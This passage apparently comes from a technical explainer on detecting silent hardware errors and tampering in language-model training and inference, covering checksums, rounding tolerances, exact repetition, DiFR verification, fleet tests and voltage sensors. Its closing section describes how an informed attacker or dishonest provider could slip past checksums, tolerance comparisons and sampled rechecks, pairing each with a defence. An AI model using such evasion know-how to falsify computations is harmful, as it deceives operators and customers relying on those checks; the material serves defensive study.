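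For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check adds less than 0.1 percent to the arithmetic. Altenbernd and colleagues still measured a slowdown of 6 to 13 percent. Memory access often limits the speed of language models, and Huang and colleagues point out that checksums add more memory accesses. They therefore protected only the most vulnerable layers. This recovered most of the accuracy lost to faults, with a fraction of the overhead of protecting every layer.

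### Why rounding forces a tolerance

The example used small whole numbers, which a GPU can store exactly. Between 256 and 512, the BF16 format can store only even numbers. If the correct values in a column are 257 and 261, a healthy GPU rounds them to 256 and 260. The rounded values add up to 516, but the checksum predicts 518. To avoid a false alarm, the software has to tolerate a difference of at least 2.

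Now suppose a fault flips the lowest mantissa bit of the 256, turning it into 258. The column then adds up to exactly 518, so the corrupted result passes the check more easily than the correct one.

The check's classical tolerance is proportional to $Ku$, where $K$ is the number of products in each sum and $u$ is the relative gap between neighbouring numbers in the format. The theory requires $Ku$ to be at most 0.01. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* calculates that for $K = 4{,}096$, $Ku$ is about 0.0005 in FP32 but 32 in BF16. It also found that the check raised false alarms on healthy machines in BF16.

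Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the rounding differences in 20,000 multiplications on a healthy GPU and used them to choose a tolerance that should produce about one false alarm per million. He then flipped single bits in the results.

| Flipped bit in a BF16 result | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Upper four exponent bits | 83% |
| Lower four exponent bits | 69% |
| Sign bit | 78% |
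| Upper four mantissa bits | 5% |
| Lowest three mantissa bits | 0% |

If every bit were equally likely to flip, the check would catch about 44 percent of single flips. Before collecting any data, Khosla set a target of catching 90 percent of exponent-bit flips, but the check caught 76 percent. It missed all 600 tests that flipped two or four of the lowest mantissa bits at once.

The rates may differ in a real network. Khosla multiplied random matrices, and the results were typically about 21 in size. The top exponent bit of such a number is already 1, so flipping it shrinks the number to almost nothing and changes the sum by only about 21. Many activations are smaller than 2, and the same flip makes them enormous, so the error is easier to detect. Khosla also used only one GPU model, an old Tesla T4.

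At a rate of one false alarm per million protected multiplications, a language model with 32 blocks and seven such multiplications in each would raise a false alarm about every 4,500 tokens. Each alarm might require only a repeated calculation, but an operator couldn't withdraw a GPU after a single alarm.

The software also has to check for NaN explicitly and treat it as an alarm, because testing whether NaN exceeds the tolerance always returns false. Khosla's analysis at first ignored non-finite results, which lowered the measured detection rate by up to 14 percentage points in some tests.

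Integer arithmetic avoids the rounding problem because sums of integers are exact unless they overflow. *ReaLM* still uses a tolerance with 8-bit integer models, to avoid recomputing when errors are too small or too rare to harm the model.

### How the checks compare

Altenbernd and colleagues compared their range limit with V-ABFT, a recent checksum that adapts its tolerance to the data. Neither check raised a false alarm in runs without faults. When the researchers flipped bits in the layer outputs of four language models, the range limit detected 99 percent as many errors as the checksum did, though both missed most mantissa flips. The checksum's tolerance is probably loose, as they suggest, since a loose range limit performed almost as well.

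In the router of a mixture-of-experts model, the range limit detected only 55 percent as many errors as the checksum. The more sensitive check is more valuable there because a small error can change which expert the router chooses.

The reported slowdowns exclude the time spent calculating the limits and tolerances, which Altenbernd and colleagues measured separately. They did not protect the multiplications inside FlashAttention, a common program for computing attention, because it combines several steps into one.

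Checksums did much worse against real defects. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* added them to FP32 training on 15 faulty machines, and they regularly raised alarms on only one. The paper suggests that the errors may have been smaller than the tolerance, may have happened outside the multiplications, or may have become rarer because the check kept the chips less busy. The check used the classical tolerance, so repeating the test with a newer checksum such as V-ABFT would show how much the tolerance contributed to the poor result.

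### Repeating the work on other hardware

The same researchers conclude that repeating calculations may be the most reliable way to find silent errors. Repeating a calculation checks every step, including those that checksums leave out. The repeat should run on another machine, because a permanently defective circuit could produce the same error twice.

Repeating every computation doubles the work, but repeating a sample adds much less. One proposal is to add an extra copy of the model to a training run. At each step, the extra copy repeats the work of one of the other copies and the gradients are compared. With 100 copies, this adds about 1 percent to the hardware. If the copies were checked in turn, a GPU that made errors at every step would be detected within about 100 steps, but a one-off error would have only a 1 percent chance of detection. Google did something similar for Gemini, using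 spare machines to scan for silent errors.

### Why healthy GPUs can disagree

Comparing two runs works best when healthy machines give identical results, but they often don't, because the order of additions affects rounding. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. FP32 has the same problem with larger numbers.

A GPU splits long sums among many parallel units, and the software often chooses the split according to the batch size (the number of requests it processes together). The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different activations when the server is busy, which can change a token and then the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and produced 80 different answers.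 *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9 percent across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size.

Most of this variation is predictable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that repeated runs matched bit for bit when the GPU model, software, number format, batch size and division of work between GPUs stayed the same. Outputs also matched between A100 cards from two cloud providers. The exception was a program for certain compressed models, because its parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

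An operator who records these settings can repeat a calculation exactly, so any bit that differs indicates a hardware error or a mistake in the record. This would catch an error in even the lowest mantissa bit, which checksums miss. Cankaya didn't test the method on defective GPUs, but *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* used the same principle to compare faulty machines with healthy ones.

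Operators can also change the software so that the batch size no longer affects the results. Early programs of this kind made matrix multiplication about 20 percent slower, although Cankaya notes that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 claim minimal overhead for theirs. ReproFuse, the system in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, also gives identical results on different generations of GPU. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates tokens with ordinary fast programs, checks them using a fixed order of additions and rolls back any that differ.

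A mismatch is hard to interpret without such controls. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four of 20 runs of the same model on the same input produced different tokens. Software is the more likely cause, but a silent hardware error could have the same effect.

### Comparing activations within a tolerance

If the second machine has a different GPU or different software, the comparison needs a tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues developed two methods for checking whether a company serves the model it claims to serve. Activation-DiFR compresses each token's activations into a few numbers by multiplying them by a random matrix that the company and the checker share. The checker recomputes the activations, compresses them the same way, and measures the distance between the two results. Token-DiFR compares only the output tokens, with the company and the checker using the same random seed.

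The table shows roughly how many tokens each method needed to detect a change in the number format almost perfectly, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

| Unauthorised change | Activation-DiFR | Token-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in 4 bits | 1–4 | 100–500 |
| KV cache in 8 bits | 4–20 | 1,000–5,000 |

Checking an answer is often three to five times faster than generating it, because the checker already has the whole answer and can process it like a prompt. Rechecking 1 percent of answers would therefore add about 0.3 percent to the computing time.

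These results don't show how well either method detects hardware errors. A wrong number format affects every token, while a brief fault may affect only one, and averaging over hundreds of tokens would hide it. The closest test simulated a software bug that chose 1 percent of tokens at random from the most likely candidates. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the average Token-DiFR score couldn't detect the mildest version. Scores that gave more weight to rare, large differences could detect it, and they would probably work better for hardware errors too.

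### Fleet testing

Fleet testing looks for defective chips instead of wrong activations. A machine runs calculations with known answers, and the operator withdraws it if any result is wrong. Dixit and colleagues describe two systems that Meta used for its CPUs in 2022:

- Fleetscanner tests machines that are already out of service for upgrades or repairs. Its tests can run for minutes, but a machine may wait a long time for its next test.
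- Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds alongside normal work. A new test can reach the whole fleet quickly, but it has to be short enough not to disturb other programs.

Meta repeats its tests because a chip that passes once may fail later. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* describes a cloud provider that retests its AI machines whenever a customer returns one.

Neither company can run long tests while a machine is busy. If a GPU became defective at a random time during a three-month job, it would stay in use for another six weeks on average before its next full test. Fleet tests also can't catch a one-off particle strike or a deliberate fault on a healthy chip, because neither leaves a defect.

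### Voltage, clock and temperature sensors

Sensors can detect conditions that might cause an error, such as a dip in voltage or an irregular clock signal, but they can't detect whether a result is wrong. Many of the errors in Alibaba's defective CPUs happened within the permitted temperature range, so a temperature alarm would have missed them. Software could still use sensor readings to choose which calculations to repeat.

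In *Concurrent Fault Detection for Binary Neural Network Accelerators via On-Chip Voltage Monitoring*, Meyers, Sadeghipour Roodsari and Tahoori (2026) tried to detect wrong activations from changes in the chip's voltage. A wrong activation changes which circuits switch, which slightly changes the voltage. They trained a simple detector on voltage readings from FPGAs that ran small image networks with one-bit weights and activations.

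A single reading was often too noisy. In one example from the paper, the detector caught 95 percent of faults but also raised an alarm on 36 percent of normal runs. Requiring alarms in at least nine of 11 runs would cut false alarms to about 0.3 percent and raise detection to 98 percent, if the runs are independent. By combining runs, Meyers and colleagues detected over 99 percent of most faults without false alarms. For faulty logic, this took three to five runs on one network and up to 25 on another.

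This works only for faults that last for several runs. The tests also corrupted at least 1 percent of the weights or neuron signals, far more than a single flipped bit. On a data-centre GPU, which performs many operations at once, one wrong activation would probably change the voltage too little to measure.

### Containing an error

A check limits the damage only if the software stops using the wrong value. After an alarm, the software can repeat the calculation, preferably on another GPU, and delete everything that depended on the first result. In a language model, this includes the affected keys and values in the KV cache. Altenbernd and colleagues found fewer undetected changes in the output when they switched the cache off, because the model then recomputed the keys and values at every step. Leaving the cache off all the time would require far more computation.

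A check that takes less computation would suit the shared cache blocks that Yamamoto and Matsuura studied. Because full blocks never change, the software could store an exact checksum of each block's bits and verify it before each use. The comparison would need no tolerance for rounding error. It would catch a bit that flipped in memory, but not a value that was already wrong when the software stored it.

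During training, repeating a suspicious step helps only if the software catches the error before it updates the weights. After that, the operator has to return to a copy of the model saved before the fault, which requires knowing when the errors began.

### An attacker who knows the check

An accidental error doesn't adapt to a check, but an attacker can look for errors that the check allows.

| Protection | How an informed attacker could avoid it | What would help |
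|---|---|---|
| Range limit or monitor | Use wrong values of ordinary size | A more sensitive check |
| Checksum | Make changes that cancel out | Secret random multipliers |
| Comparison within a tolerance | Keep each change small | Exact repetition |
| Repetition of a sample | Attack only a few answers | Unpredictable or more frequent checks |
| Fleet test | Attack a healthy chip | Checks during normal work |

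In the checksum example, an attacker could raise the 50 to 58 and lower the 22 to 14 without changing the second column's sum of 72. The row sums would reveal this change, but the attacker could keep every row and column sum correct by adding 8 to two diagonally opposite numbers and subtracting 8 from the other two.

Secret multipliers prevent this. Suppose the software secretly counts the first row once and the second row twice. The correct total for the second column is then 22 + 2 × 50 = 122, but the altered column gives 14 + 2 × 58 = 130. An attacker who doesn't know the multipliers can make the changes cancel only by luck, although very small changes can still go undetected because they fall within the tolerance.

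Voltage glitches are too crude to make such careful changes. An attacker who has used Rowhammer to take over the GPU's memory could make these changes easily, but could also alter the activations before the multiplication or tamper with the checking program. Against this attacker, the check has to run on a machine they don't control. Repeating the computation there also detects attacks that leave the activations intact, such as the glitch that Malik and colleagues used to make a circuit skip the highest score.

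Rechecking a random sample of answers protects poorly against an attacker who alters only a few. If the operator rechecks 1 percent of answers and the attacker alters five, the chance of catching at least one altered answer is about 5 percent.

Karvonen and colleagues tested one informed attack, by a dishonest provider rather than someone causing faults. A simple check measures the probability that the correct model assigns to the provider's tokens. A provider that secretly used a compressed model could make this check little better than guessing by adjusting the randomness of its output. Token-DiFR still detected the compression. Activation-DiFR has a different weakness. A provider could invent an answer and then compute genuine activations for it, which would match even though the model would never have generated those tokens.

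An attacker can hide changes among ordinary rounding differences, so Cankaya argues for exact repetition. The provider would have to report the batch size and other settings, and the checker could then reject any answer that differs by even one bit.

Cryptographic proofs can show that a calculation was correct without repeating it, but they are far too slow for routine use. In *Seal, Then Sample*, producing a proof for five of the 163 parts of a single run of a 70-billion-parameter model took about 13.9 hours, and checking it took 46 seconds. If the checker picks the five parts at random and only one of the 163 contains an error, the proof has about a 3 percent chance of covering it.

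Locking a GPU's power controls would block attacks like Lightning, though not physical glitches. It would also stop an owner from accidentally undervolting the card too far.

With hardware attestation, a chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a report of its identity, firmware and security settings. A customer could use the report to refuse a GPU with unlocked power controls or with ECC switched off, if the report includes those settings. But the report doesn't show whether the chip's results are right, so a GPU with a defective tensor core could pass, as could one that an intruder glitches after the report is signed. The customer would still have to check some of the results on another machine.
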